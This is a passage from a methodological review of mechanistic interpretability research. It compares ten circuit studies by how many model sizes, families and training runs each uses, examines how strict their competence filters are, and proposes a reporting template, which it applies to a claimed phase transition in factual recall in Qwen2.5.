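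$$\frac{2(n-1)}{2^n}$$

This is 50% for three models and 16% for six. Venkatesh notes that the most important head for IOI also moves to layer 0 between the same two sizes, but both results come from the same models, so this is not independent confirmation. Demonstrating a phase transition would require testing several sizes within the range, preferably with more than one training run of each.

### Ten studies compared

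There appears to be no systematic survey of how many sizes, families and seeds interpretability studies use. The closest is *Position* (2026), which checks whether ten papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. The table below is only an illustration. It covers ten of the studies discussed here, and studies that compare models at all are probably more careful about generalisation than most. The "Sizes" column gives the largest number of model sizes each study examined in one family.

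| Study | Sizes | Families | Training runs per model | Causal test | Compared with | Task competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | 4 | 1 | 9 | None | – | Not relevant to the attention test |
| Rivière and Trott | 2 | 1 | 9 at the smallest size | Ablation | Other heads in the same layer | Scores reported |
| Gupta and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 1 | Ablation | Same ablation with compensation blocked | At least 99% correct |
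| Xu (four tasks) | 1 | 3 | 1 | Ablation | Random heads, up to ten sets | Scores reported |
| Bhardia and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 1 | Patching | All other heads | At least 98% correct |
| Han and colleagues (neurons) | 2 | 4, plus GPT-2 | 1 | Ablation | Neurons for other tasks | Scores reported for GPT-2 |
| Venkatesh | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ablation | One random head, for IOI | Scores reported; known facts only |
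| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 1 | Ablation | Random heads without a role | Correctly answered pairs only |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 1 | Ablation | Equal number of random heads | Scores reported for two further tasks |
| Nam and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 1, with ten fits | Ablation | Heads scored as irrelevant | Scores reported for one model |

Nine of the ten studies include a causal test, but only two use more than one training run, and both are limited to Pythia. None of the ten combines at least three sizes, two families and repeated training runs, so none can separate the effects of size, family and chance.

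A table like this shows only what papers report. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which audits five papers, notes that its own method has the same limit, because readers cannot see a control that researchers ran but did not write up.

The table also omits how strict each check was. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs of true-or-false questions where the model answered both versions correctly. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, while Llama did so in 38.4% and Qwen3-8B in 75.4%. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, lucky guesses would make up about 53% of Llama's correct pairs but only 11% of Qwen3-8B's. Passing the filter is therefore much weaker evidence of competence for Llama than for Qwen3-8B.

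*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, shows that fuller reporting is practical. It searches for circuits in six model families on two tasks, IOI and greater-than. For all twelve combinations of family and task, it reports patching and ablation results, two baselines (random circuits and circuits of the same size) and stability across three data samples. The slowest search took about six minutes. But the study covers only one model per family and includes no repeated training runs.

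### A reporting template

Some recent proposals would make these omissions easier to spot. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether an explanation of a circuit gives explicit evidence for each item on a list. The checklist in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes checking whether a finding can be verified on a new model with at least one example, and whether replicated results are stable across runs. A single example in a new model would support only the claim that the component is present in that model.

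The template below lists what a reader needs to judge a claim about size. The right-hand column applies it to Venkatesh's phase transition.

| What to report | Factual recall in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Factual recall comes to depend on the first layer above a critical size between 0.5B and 1.5B |
| Models | 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, with 24, 28 and 28 layers and 48, 56 and 112 value heads |
| Other differences between sizes | Number of layers, heads per layer and width of the residual stream |
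| Training runs | One per model |
| Task competence | 267, 299 and 330 of 493 facts passed the filter for known answers; no score for guessing |
| Threshold | Number of heads removed to lose 80% of accuracy; no null test |
| Result at each size | Accuracy falls by 36.4%, 97.2% and 92.8% without the first layer's heads |
| Position of the top head | Layer 4 of 24, then layer 0 of 28 in both larger models, counting from 0 |
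| Controls | Removal of other layers; no random heads from the same layer and no test on ordinary text |
| Conflicting figures | For the 0.5B model, the text gives eight removals and the table gives one |
| Supported conclusion | The two larger models depend more on the first layer; the cause and suddenness of the change remain unknown |

Several of the gaps could be filled with little extra work. The test on ordinary text could use the same models, and Qwen2.5-3B is already available as a fourth size. More models would have to be trained only to compare repeated training runs or to test sizes between 0.5B and 1.5B.
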